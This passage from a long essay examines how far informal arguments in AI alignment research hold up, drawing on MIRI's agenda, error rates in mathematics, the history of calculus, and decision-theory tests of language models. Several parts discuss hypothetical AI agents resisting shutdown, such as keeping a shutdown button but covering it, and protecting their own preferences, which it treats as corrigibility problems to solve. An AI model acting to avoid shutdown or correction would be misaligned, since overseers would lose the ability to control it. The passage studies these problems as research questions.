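| Vingean reflection | A way to reason about agents smarter than oneself | Narrower conditions: no coordination problems, among others |
| Löbian obstacle | High confidence in agents that reason similarly | Narrower conditions: goals with deadlines, or inexact trust |
| Corrigibility | Reasoning that allows for one's own flaws | Narrower conditions: an agent already trying to serve people |
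| Utility indifference | Preferences that switch on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch | Narrower conditions: people must keep control of all subagents |
| Domesticity | An incentive to have little impact on the world | Narrower conditions: small simulated worlds |
| Multi-level world-models | Models at several levels of detail, built from sense data | Not supplied |
| Ambiguity identification | A way to notice what the training examples leave open | Narrower conditions: rival models that disagree |
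| Operator modeling | An accurate model of a person from which to read off preferences | Not supplied |
| Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What to do when unsure what one ought to do | Philosophers still disagree |

In twelve years, researchers have fully supplied two of the fourteen technical items, supplied seven under narrower conditions, and not supplied the other five. The entries for domesticity and ambiguity identification are the most generous. For domesticity, penalties for side effects have worked in toy environments. For ambiguity identification, a system can compare several models that fit the same examples, but this reveals an ambiguity only when those models disagree about it.

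Both complete successes deal with uncertainty about logical statements, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for. By 2014, Hutter and others had defined a prior with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no program could approximate it. Logical induction succeeded in 2016 with weaker guarantees.

In a public question session held by MIRI (2016), Soares recalled that he had named five big open problems the year before and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought logical induction already amounted to serious progress on two, and maybe three. The other problems included identifying the best available decision and finding what a goal refers to in a realistic world-model, and both are still open.

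These figures measure how many of the capacities known to be missing were later supplied, not how often prose misleads. Every item on the agenda was an admitted gap, so none could surprise its readers. A field could close none of its known gaps without misleading anyone, or close them all and keep running into new ones.

The list was also not a random sample of missing capacities. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems where they thought progress was possible, which should raise the success rate, and where few people were working, which probably lowers it. The fourteen entries are not independent trials either, because several overlap. For example, an acceptable theory of logical counterfactuals would provide much of a general theory of counterfactuals.

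### Error rates in mathematics

Mathematicians also rely on prose arguments, and they can usually settle whether one is wrong. The best-known figures on errors in mathematics papers come from reviews written for *Mathematical Reviews* by the algebraist George Bergman, one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, went through all 84 reviews and counted 28 papers with a serious error, meaning a false statement that the author believed and could not easily correct. In 11 of the 28, a stated result was itself wrong. Two theorems failed because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes. Lamport warns that the papers all came from one small field and were not randomly selected.

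*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) restates in a formal language the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a top journal. Seven of the theorems (14%) were false as printed because an assumption was missing. One of them gives an upper limit for a positive number as a product that includes the logarithm of a size ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, which makes the limit 0 too, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. Nearly all the omissions were this trivial, and an expert reader would have filled them in without noticing. The sample favors theorems that are easy to state formally, so the rate may not hold for others.

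Automated audits cover far more papers but are harder to interpret. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers and flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, most often in the mathematics and formulas. A rate that high mainly shows that the checker counts small slips. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports error rates between 3.6% and 13.6% across branches of mathematics, but gives no false-alarm rate. It lists seven works by Euler as containing errors, and reports that the AI system also made mistakes on four of them. Its figures are weak evidence, since it also gives two different error rates for category theory, 0% and 6.1%.

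AI-written mathematics provides a newer example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them (about 0.4%) the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

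That figure is not the model's error rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts were already a selection. Withdrawals also leave out repairable errors. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) counts 12 other manuscripts that OpenAI had corrected by the middle of the month. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

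The main results have held up well elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result. Lamport's figures show a similar pattern for human authors. For 17 of the 28 faulty papers, Bergman reported a bad proof but did not report that the result was false.

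### Why the figures transfer poorly

The error rates in mathematics range from under 1% to about a third, depending on what counts as an error and how hard people looked, but each confirmed error is an error by everyone's standards. OpenAI and its critics, for example, already agreed on what a minus sign means. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, explains that a computer can check whether a proof establishes a statement once people have fixed the statement and its assumptions. Prose arguments in alignment usually don't fix both. People can't judge whether Omohundro was wrong about self-improving systems until they decide whether his systems need proof before they trust a successor. jessicata denies that there is a fact of the matter about counterlogicals at all.

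Writing a formal statement correctly is difficult even when nobody disputes the definitions. Browning and colleagues worked by hand for ten months and reviewed every statement, but a later audit found mistakes in 11 of their 50 formal versions. They could correct these by checking the printed theorems or asking the people who had proved them. Somebody who formalizes "the agent considers what would happen if it chose differently" has no printed theorem to check, so if the formalization fails, the fault may be in the argument or only in the translation.

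The repairs differ as well. A mathematician loses nothing by requiring ℓ to be at least 2. The power-seeking theorems add the assumption that every reassignment of an agent's rewards counts equally, and Thorstad and his opponents disagree mainly about whether we can learn anything about real AI systems from that assumption.

Mathematics has a few disputes of this kind. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that one step had a gap that no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. A journal published the proof in 2021 after refereeing, but Fukui notes that mathematicians in general have not accepted it. It is hard to say whether an error rate should count such a proof as an error, and the same difficulty applies to most rows of the first table.

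### Did anyone act on a claim that failed?

A misleading argument does more harm if people make decisions based on it. This has clearly happened in cryptography. One example Bernstein lists is a 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that became an international standard. In 2018, two researchers found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the method.

The closest parallels in alignment are cases where informal arguments influenced what people chose to study. Soares and Fallenstein justify their agenda partly by Omohundro's claim that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, from which they infer that most goals would put a highly intelligent system at odds with people. They also use his claim that agents protect their preferences to motivate the work on corrigibility. These two arguments have turned out to need extra premises or weaker kinds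 of trust, but that does not make them false, and research on off switches could be worthwhile even if only some AI systems would resist being switched off.

A stronger candidate is the agenda's statement that updateless decision theory "systematically outperforms causal decision theory". Dai's list of unsolved problems includes a population in which a few causal agents do better than the updateless majority. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented the work as showing how puzzling decision theory is. By then he was no longer sure that the updateless approach was on the right track, and he had turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.

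Outsiders were divided over MIRI's priorities. In MIRI's question session, its staff reported that the agenda had received one of the larger grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They also said that research advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, another funder, doubted that work on decision theory, logical uncertainty or reasoning about smarter agents was likely to matter for safety. No leading decision theorist had given MIRI's work on decision theory a significant public endorsement. MIRI had told all the funders in its agenda that the capacities were missing, but the funders disagreed about whether those capacities were important.

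## Does a failed formalization count against the argument?

Nobody has yet given a procedure for two of the twelve capacities counted above, and a theorem rules out a third as stated. People who accept that count can still disagree about whether it weakens the arguments. Some think an argument is worth little until somebody can write down what its agent does. Others point out that mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before anyone defined the derivative precisely, and usually got the right answers.

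### Not knowing what the problem is

Nate Soares defended the stricter view in the MIRI post that described the diamond machine. He wrote that until people understand a problem formally, they "can't be quite sure what the problem is", and may overlook holes in their reasoning or be unable to tell whether they are making progress.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript of a 2013 discussion, shows how this can happen. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI answer questions from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Near the end, Yudkowsky asks for an agent that keeps its shutdown button while it rewrites itself. Steinhardt says he would be somewhat surprised if known techniques didn't already solve this, and he proposes formal versions on the spot.

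In his first version, a machine reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions or so and must stop if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objects that this describes the computer a mind runs on, and that the mind would build itself a different computer as soon as it could. In a later version, the agent maximizes utility while always keeping a shutdown button. Yudkowsky answers that this agent could keep the button and put a hand in front of it.

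After several more attempts, Steinhardt says he thinks he understands the problem Yudkowsky cares about. His versions were clear, and he expected the easy ones to be solvable, but none of them covered an agent that has a reason to avoid shutdown but still lets people press the button. The failures showed that the English request was unclear, not that nobody could meet it. Two years later, *Corrigibility* listed two separate requirements, that an agent obey a button press and that it have no reason to prevent one.

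People can understand a task before they can program it, and the stricter view goes too far if it denies this. Poe knew what it would mean for a machine to play chess, since anyone could check whether its moves were legal and who had won. Soares himself allows that neural-network researchers could probably have gotten quite far without probability theory. They would have lacked some useful tools, such as a way to spot things a system can never learn because it initially assigns them zero probability.

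### Calculus before limits

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century. To find how fast x² grows, a user of the new method increased x by a tiny amount o and divided the change in x² by o:

((x + o)² − x²) / o = 2x + o

He then threw away the leftover o and gave the answer as 2x. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley complained that o had to be nonzero when mathematicians divided by it and zero when they threw it away. Berkeley was right that the reasoning was flawed, but 2x was the right answer. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and others repaired the reasoning by defining the answer as the limit that the ratio approaches as o shrinks. Long before that, astronomers had used calculus to predict the 1759 return of Halley's comet to within about a month.

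The same informal methods also led to nonsense. The endless sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … comes to 0 if we pair the terms from the start, since each pair is 0, but it comes to 1 if we set the first 1 aside and pair up the rest. The formula 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − … gives 1/2 when x is 1, and Leibniz and Leonhard Euler accepted that answer.

Even attempts at rigor went wrong. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is continuous too. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

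sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

This sum follows the straight line x/2 as x approaches π, and then suddenly drops.

Early users of calculus were most reliable where they had some other way to check their answers. They could check a predicted comet's return by observation, but they couldn't measure the sum of an endless series. Counterlogicals are more like the series, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a fixed function had given a different output. The calculus precedent gives more support to arguments that people can test, such as the claim that honest debaters beat liars, which Barnes and Christiano tested with human debaters.

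### Probability before axioms

In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and in 1933, Andrey Kolmogorov published the modern axioms of probability. Soares treats this history as a model for MIRI's work. He says people who tried to formalize uncertainty kept reasoning themselves into contradictions, and that the subject became known as a "theory of misfortune" before Kolmogorov and others gave it foundations.

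Some of the early mistakes were simple. In 1754 Jean le Rond d'Alembert, one of Europe's leading mathematicians, argued that the chance of getting at least one head in two coin tosses was 2/3. He reasoned that the game stops if the first toss is heads, which leaves three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails twice. But the first case is twice as likely as either of the others, so the chance is 3/4. Anyone could have found the error without axioms by repeating the game a few hundred times.

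A puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 is harder to settle by experiment. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
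| Pick its distance from the center at random | 1/2 |
| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Under Kolmogorov's axioms, whoever asks the question has to specify how the random line is chosen. The paradox then disappears, although the axioms themselves don't determine which of these answers is right.

Newcomb's problem, like Bertrand's, has produced conflicting answers. Sjölander notes that Nozick himself presented two seemingly valid arguments from the same description, one for taking a single box and one for taking both. More precise wording resolves the conflict in Bertrand's problem, since everyone accepts all three answers once they know how each line was chosen. It would also settle some disputes about Newcomb's problem, but decision theorists can agree on every detail of how the predictor works and still disagree about what the agent should do.

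### When the formal language is at fault

A formalization can also fail because researchers chose the wrong formal language. Chris Leong thinks this happened with the five-and-ten problem, in which a valid proof leads an agent to take the smaller bill. In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, he blames an attempt to "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if". The "if" of formal logic differs from what people mean when they say "if I had taken the $10, I would be richer". Leong expects almost any other system to avoid the problem, so he gives a new system little credit for avoiding it.

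Leong was commenting on a proposal to use linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises as a recipe uses up ingredients. The proposal's author replied that other approaches have trouble too. An evidential agent that is certain to take the $5 can't calculate what the $10 is worth. A causal agent avoids this by imagining an action that the laws of physics rule out. Suppose a demon would destroy the universe if it ever saw a violation of physics. No violation ever happens, so the demon should make no difference, but it interferes with the causal agent's reasoning about every action except the one it will take. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realized, though he still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

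Leong's explanation therefore accounts for the spurious proofs but not the whole difficulty. All three approaches have trouble when an agent that could work out its own action tries to imagine taking a different one. If a problem keeps recurring after researchers change the formal language, the English description is probably part of the cause.

The Löbian obstacle is a better example of a problem that depends on the formal language. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky says it is entirely possible that the obstacle will never arise in the eventual theory of AI. His example of a way around it was Paul Christiano's work on probabilistic reflection. Steinhardt admits he had heard Yudkowsky call it "not a huge obstacle" several times and had always assumed this meant a minor obstacle rather than possibly no obstacle at all. MIRI valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people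 to work on.

### When the mathematics misleads

Some critics of agent foundations, the line of research behind MIRI's 2014 agenda, worry more about formalizations that seem to succeed than about ones that fail. In one forum exchange, a defender of the field said researchers can make rough sketches in mathematics as well as in words. A critic agreed but said people who find a convenient mathematical model tend to look for confirmation of it instead of asking whether it makes sense.

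Another critic compared agent foundations to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who used graphs and algebraic symbols to present ideas about language and desire. The critic thought researchers in the field sometimes leave their assumptions unstated, and wanted them to link their theories to explicit axioms. Some readers objected that the critic's post accused the field of being both too vague and too attached to formalism. But a paper can have both faults if it proves precise theorems about terms that nobody has connected to real systems.

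In a separate exchange about safety guarantees, a skeptic imagined an engineer who assumes that no force on a bridge will exceed K and proves that the bridge will stand. It collapses anyway, because the engineer chose K without considering resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes build up. The other participant replied that the equations of motion already predict resonance, so a good theory can reveal dangers nobody thought to list. This is a fair defense of theory, but the engineer still has to choose the right equations and K.

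A successful formalization doesn't vindicate an argument until somebody has compared its assumptions with the prose. A computer checked Li's proof of the expected utility theorem, but the result turned out to cover only agents that are indifferent between all options. The original theorem about debate was correct, but it assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

In 2013, Karnofsky preferred to wait. He agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought this would be much easier in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI". A more recent critic complained that agent foundations researchers now have such laboratories and rarely use them. Their theories are supposed to apply to any agent, but hardly anyone has looked inside a language model to see whether it uses logical induction or functional decision theory.

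### What language models show

Language models are programs, and they readily discuss what would happen if they chose differently. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* includes an example from Kimi K2.6, a model made by Moonshot AI. Kimi had to set a price at a market stall, knowing the other seller was a copy of itself reading the same instructions. Both sellers would do well if they kept the standard price, but each could gain by undercutting the other.

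Kimi first reasoned that undercutting was better whatever the copy did. After changing its mind several times, it decided that it was "effectively choosing for both" and kept the standard price. It also remarked that puzzles like this are often designed to get models to cooperate with their copies. We can't tell from the transcript how much this guess affected the choice.

The researchers then trained Kimi on such games by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. They scored each of 16 answers by its average score against the other 15. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07. The training therefore favors defection, even though two copies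 that always cooperate do better than two that always defect.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. It also called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. But this verdict depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma, Kimi still never said yes, although many of the forum's users favor cooperating.

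*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test of seven models, found a different inconsistency. (The last word of the title refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) All seven chose one box in the standard Newcomb's problem. The tester then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth

0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

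and both boxes are worth

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

DeepSeek and Grok both did this calculation. DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, but Grok still took one. The post calls Grok's choice more principled, but it is unclear which principle supports it. Functional decision theory uses the same two figures as evidential decision theory here, and causal decision theory always recommends taking both boxes, so all three theories favor taking both.

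Some of the models' reasoning is regular enough to formalize after the fact. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* models an agent who thinks that if she changes her strategy, the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stick to the old one. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3. If both players are cooperating, she expects a switch to defection to pay

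b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than 2 if b is above one half, so she keeps cooperating. Six of the nine models in the study behaved roughly like this, but they didn't cooperate fully until the similarity score reached 60% to 80%. The researchers offer the formula as a description of how models behave and don't expect to settle whether an ideal agent would reason this way.

The formula also gives no way to calculate b, and the models estimated it poorly. The researchers compared models by their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When the similarity score reflected how often the answers matched, the players defected almost every time and got less than 2% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the models judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores. They then cooperated more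 and got about 62% of the gain, although their scores were based on weak evidence that they would choose alike.

Models also disagree with each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gave 25 models the same repeated prisoner's dilemma and the same prompt. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of a model's rate was the company that made it. More than one strategy can be reasonable in a repeated game, so this doesn't prove that any model reasoned badly, but it gives no sign that they have all found the same correct method.

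More capable models do tend to favor evidential over causal decision theory, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Perhaps better reasoners recognize a better theory, or perhaps they have learned more from writers who prefer it. It is hard to tell which from test scores. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the decision theory benchmark DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. A perfect score on the 407 wouldn't show which theory is correct.

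The lack of a theory matters less when results can correct mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied populations of language-model agents that wrote programs to play against each other, with some agents told to cooperate, some to deceive and some to maximize their own payoffs. These populations came close to program equilibria. The payoffs showed which programs worked, but they can't be used to test whether Kimi was right about what its copy would have done.

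Language models therefore add little to the older observation that people can talk sensibly about such choices. A program can now produce this kind of reasoning, but nobody can yet say what procedure it follows or when its answers are right.

### Three kinds of failure

A failed formalization defeats an argument only if a theorem rules out exactly the capacity the argument needs. For example, two machines playing matching pennies can't both predict each other correctly and both pick the winning reply. That defeats any argument in which all the players are perfect predictors. Löb's theorem defeats an argument about self-improving AI only if the AI must prove that its successor's proof system is sound.

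A failed formalization shows that a claim is ambiguous if people can write several precise versions of it that give different answers, as with Bertrand's random line or Steinhardt's shutdown buttons. The ambiguity is harmless if the argument's conclusion holds in every version. Otherwise, nobody should rely on the conclusion until its supporters say which version they mean. For instance, the claim that honest debaters win holds if they have unlimited computing power but can fail if they don't.

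If there is neither a theorem nor a set of working versions to choose from, the failure shows only that no one has succeeded yet. Success can take centuries. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, and later mathematicians replaced his infinitely small quantities with limits. Abraham Robinson constructed a consistent number system that contains such quantities only in the 1960s. Counterlogicals and the diamond machine's ranking step are still in this position. jessicata argues that there are no facts about counterlogicals to discover, but no theorem establishes this.

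A failed formalization should still lower our confidence in an argument, especially if many people have tried different methods and hit the same difficulty. How much depends on what else supports the conclusion. Berkeley's readers could see that calculus gave correct answers about curves and planets, but arguments that depend on counterlogicals have no comparable record. Sometimes, though, researchers can reach the same conclusion without the missing capacity, as they did in showing that two copies of FairBot cooperate.

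## Which checks would expose a missing capacity earlier?

Most of the gaps described so far were found only after someone had spent months on a formalization. A careful writer could have found many of them in an afternoon by asking the right question about each step of the argument. Finding them looks easier in hindsight than it was, so the verdicts below on which check would have exposed which gap probably overrate the checks.

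### Could anyone program it on a computer of any size?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both recommend asking whether one could write the program for a proposal if computing power were unlimited. To run the test, the writer turns the proposal into code one step at a time and marks every step she can describe only in English. Any step still marked at the end is missing an idea that faster hardware won't supply. Soares, in his post for MIRI, adds that people who can't say how they would write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter probably aren't ready to design a practical version.

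Poe misread such a result in his essay on the chess-playing Turk, where he treated a missing idea as proof that no machine could play chess. He argued that no chess move follows necessarily from the one before, and that the opponent's free choices would disrupt even a machine whose own moves were fixed.

Shannon's 1950 algorithm answers both of Poe's points. The machine can list all the legal moves, so it doesn't have to derive a single next move from the position. It can also prepare a reply to every move the opponent might make, so it doesn't have to foresee which one the opponent will choose. The tree of continuations is finite, since a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every step of the calculation follows necessarily from the one before, as Poe said, and the program still plays perfect chess. Deep Blue's engineers needed further ideas, such as alpha-beta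 pruning, which lets a program skip branches that can't affect its choice.

This test would have exposed four of the nine capacities in the earlier count that researchers have not fully supplied. A programmer would get stuck on the diamond-maker's ranking step, Dai's counterlogicals, and the supposition that two players' shared reasoning came out differently. She would also notice that two perfectly rational players who predict each other by simulation never finish, however fast their computers are.

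The test would have missed the other five. Soares cites AIXI's method as the known brute-force solution for learning from rewards. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is a short program, and anyone with the two utility functions and a model of the world can calculate the off-switch formula. In the remaining two cases, unlimited computing power hides the missing capacity. A parent that can work out everything its successor will do doesn't need to trust it, and an honest debater who can check every step always knows where the lie is. One can adapt the test to such cases by requiring that the systems an agent reasons about be at least as powerful as the agent.

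### Who supplies each input?

Another check is to list, sentence by sentence, everything the agent needs to follow the argument, and to note where each item comes from. The source may be the story or a known algorithm. If an item comes only from the person making the argument, the agent lacks that capacity.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a good place to try this, because Yudkowsky and Soares spell out the functional agent's reasoning in five sentences. The table paraphrases them and splits the last one in two.

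| What the agent thinks | What she needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| My twin and I are both following this course of reasoning | The fact that the twins reason alike, and a way to refer to her own reasoning | The story; quining |
| The question is how it should end | A list of possible conclusions | The story |
| If it favors cooperating, we both cooperate and I get $1,000,000 | The payoffs, and what follows from the conclusion that she does reach | The story; ordinary deduction |
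| If it favors defecting, we both defect and I get $1,000 | The payoffs, and what follows from a conclusion that she does not reach | The story; Yudkowsky and Soares, who draw the graph |
| I would be better off in the first case | A comparison of two numbers | Arithmetic |
| So this reasoning hereby ends in cooperation | A way to turn the comparison into an action | A program that returns the better option |

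The only missing item is a method that works for both the sentence about cooperating and the one about defecting. A reader could easily overlook this because the two sentences have the same form. But her reasoning ends in cooperation, so the first describes what actually happens and the second is a counterlogical. She needs one method for both because she can't tell which is which until she has finished reasoning.

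Yudkowsky and Soares openly set aside the question of how the agent manages "this feat of imagination." They require only that, when she imagines a different output, she changes everything that depends on it and nothing else. To do this, she would need the information in the graph.

The causal agent's reasoning in the same dilemma has no such gap. The story specifies the payoffs and rules out any causal link between her action and her twin's, and Pearl's do operator lets her vary her own action while holding her twin's fixed. Yet she earns far less money, so having all the inputs an argument needs doesn't show which agent is right.

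The same check would have raised useful questions about several other arguments:

- Who tells the diamond-maker which parts of its model are carbon?
- Who tells the agent with the off switch what would have happened if nobody had pressed it?
- Who tells the honest debater which step is false?
- Who assures a parent that its successor's proofs are sound?

This check would not have exposed the problem with AIXI, whose formula specifies every input, or with the five-and-ten agent, which has the full source code of itself and its world. The result also depends on how finely the writer divides the sentences. A writer who put "a prediction of the outcome" beside the sentence about defecting, and "the agent" in the next column, would find nothing wrong.

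### Putting the agent in its own world

To find the problem with AIXI, one has to write the environment as a program that contains the agent's own code, then check whether the agent can still do each thing it is supposed to do. The checks include whether its hypotheses include this environment, whether it can reach the wire that delivers its reward, and what happens if another agent in the program is a copy of it.

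AIXI fails on the first of these questions. It considers only computable hypotheses, but the environment now contains AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. Anyone who asked the question would see this within a few minutes. The five-and-ten problem also appears only when the universe program calls the agent program. Somebody who pictured the agent in the same room as its off switch might have thought of the mechanical arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails.

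This check doesn't help with the diamond-maker, which would have trouble finding carbon in its model even if it watched the universe from outside. It also doesn't help with debate, because the honest debater's difficulty is unrelated to her being part of the world she argues about.

### A small case with numbers

The writer can also give the agent two actions and a few outcomes, put a number on each outcome, and calculate every quantity the agent uses, including those for the action it rejects. She then changes a detail that seems unimportant to the argument and calculates again. Doing this with a factory that makes 100 cars, or a bet on one coin, exposes the flaws in the off-switch formula. The same method exposes the hidden premise about the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor. Recalculating also catches slips, such as the misprinted figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's evidential calculation.

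However, the person who sets up a worked example may supply the missing capacity without noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem numerically for three agents, Eve, Carl and Fiona. Fiona follows functional decision theory and does well, but they gave her a graph with the right arrows. Repeating the calculation would not reveal that she couldn't have drawn the graph herself.

A small case may also leave out the feature that causes the trouble. Soares describes a 2002 study by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One design made no use of the capacitors, an essential part of any oscillator a person would build. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their algorithm only on a simulated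 board with the features they thought relevant, they would never have seen this. The debate about primes below 100 is similarly misleading, because with so few numbers Bob can easily find the range that contains the lie.

### Asking a hostile reader

The writer's opponents, or people acting as opponents, found some of the gaps by looking for them. A writer can look for such gaps by giving the argument to someone who rejects its conclusion and asking for a step she can't carry out or a case where the method gives a bad result. Sam Eisenstat found the counterexample to the conjecture about proof length after participants in a workshop had tried and failed. Barnes and Christiano learned about obfuscated arguments from people whose role was to defend false answers.

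Hostile readers may also overlook a missing capacity, because they tend to attack the conclusion. One-boxers and two-boxers had argued for decades about which choice in Newcomb's problem was rational before many of them asked how an agent would compute the alternatives. A reader who disagrees with the writer may still understand the words in the same way, and so fill in the same missing step.

### Gödel's ontological argument

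In 1970 Kurt Gödel used modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, to write a proof that a God-like being necessarily exists if one is possible. Philosophers and logicians had the manuscript from the early 1970s, and many of them were strongly motivated to find fault with it. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the axioms were inconsistent until 2013, when Leo-II, an automated prover, detected it. Automated provers search for proofs by themselves, while proof assistants check proofs that people or other programs write.

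Gödel calls some properties positive and defines a God-like being as one that has all of them. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the problem to his definition of essence. A property is an essence of an individual if, necessarily, anything that has that property also has all the individual's other properties. From there the contradiction takes only a few steps:

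1. Consider the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing has it, so it is trivially true that anything with this property has every other property too. The empty property is therefore an essence of every individual.
2. An individual has what Gödel calls necessary existence only if each of its essences necessarily has an instance. The empty property can't have one, so nothing has necessary existence.
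3. It is then trivially true that anything with necessary existence also lacks it.
4. Gödel's axioms make necessary existence positive, along with every property that a positive one implies. Lacking necessary existence is therefore positive as well.
5. Another axiom forbids a property and its opposite from both being positive.

The logician Dana Scott had already removed the problem when he copied out Gödel's notes, by adding the condition that an individual must have its own essence. Readers may have missed the omission because the word "essence" led them to take that condition for granted. Leo-II used only the formal definition, and it found the contradiction by blindly guessing the empty property and substituting it into that definition. McDermott's advice to rename a program's main loop G0034 is likewise meant to keep readers from assuming what a name suggests.

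On a mailing list, Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmueller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, answered that as far as he knew nobody had reported it before Leo-II. Chow is right that the repair takes one clause, but the error was in the axioms of a short and famous proof by one of the greatest logicians, and readers had missed it for some forty years. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say that the prover's refutation also took a lot of time to understand and verify.

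Provers have found or confirmed other consequences that weren't apparent from the prose. Even with Scott's repair, the axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had noticed this earlier, and a prover quickly confirmed it. Kirchner and colleagues also describe a paradox in Zalta's own theory of abstract objects. Zalta had blocked it by banning certain expressions, but Kirchner's computer study showed that it could return through descriptions the ban didn't cover.

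### The 2026 follow-up

A larger computer study by Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open, mainly about whether Gödel's argument for God's existence still works under weaker assumptions about possibility. The follow-up, *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026), answers yes to all three, but Benzmüller found his first answers too easily obtained to be convincing. Gödel had written that a combination of "any number" of positive properties is positive, and the formal version of this axiom allowed that number to be zero. In a world without a God-like being, applying the axiom to zero properties makes the absence of such a being a positive property, and the results follow almost at once.

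Benzmüller therefore required a combination to include at least two different properties, and he reached the same answers. In one version of the argument, the new requirement made a God-like being impossible until he also narrowed another clause. The computer had verified the proofs under both readings of Gödel's footnote, but a person had to point out that Gödel probably didn't mean to allow a combination of zero properties.

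Benzmüller also checked whether the proofs stayed within Gödel's own logical language. Proof assistants usually represent modal logic inside a richer logic, which can express things like "being in this particular world". A proof that uses such an expression is valid in the richer logic but may not be a proof in modal logic. He wrote detectors for these expressions in two proof assistants and concluded that every statement the earlier study proved can be proved without them.

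In an early version of his article, Benzmüller conjectured that a proof could never depend on a forbidden expression without the detectors flagging it. Björn Lindheim, working with a group of AI agents, refuted this with a proof that both detectors accepted. Each detector relied on a hand-written list of places to check, and both lists omitted the same kind of step. Benzmüller corrected the detectors and adopted a stricter criterion, which his results also meet. Checking everything in two systems had not exposed the omission because the same person had decided what to look for in both.

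### A gap that AI reviewers missed

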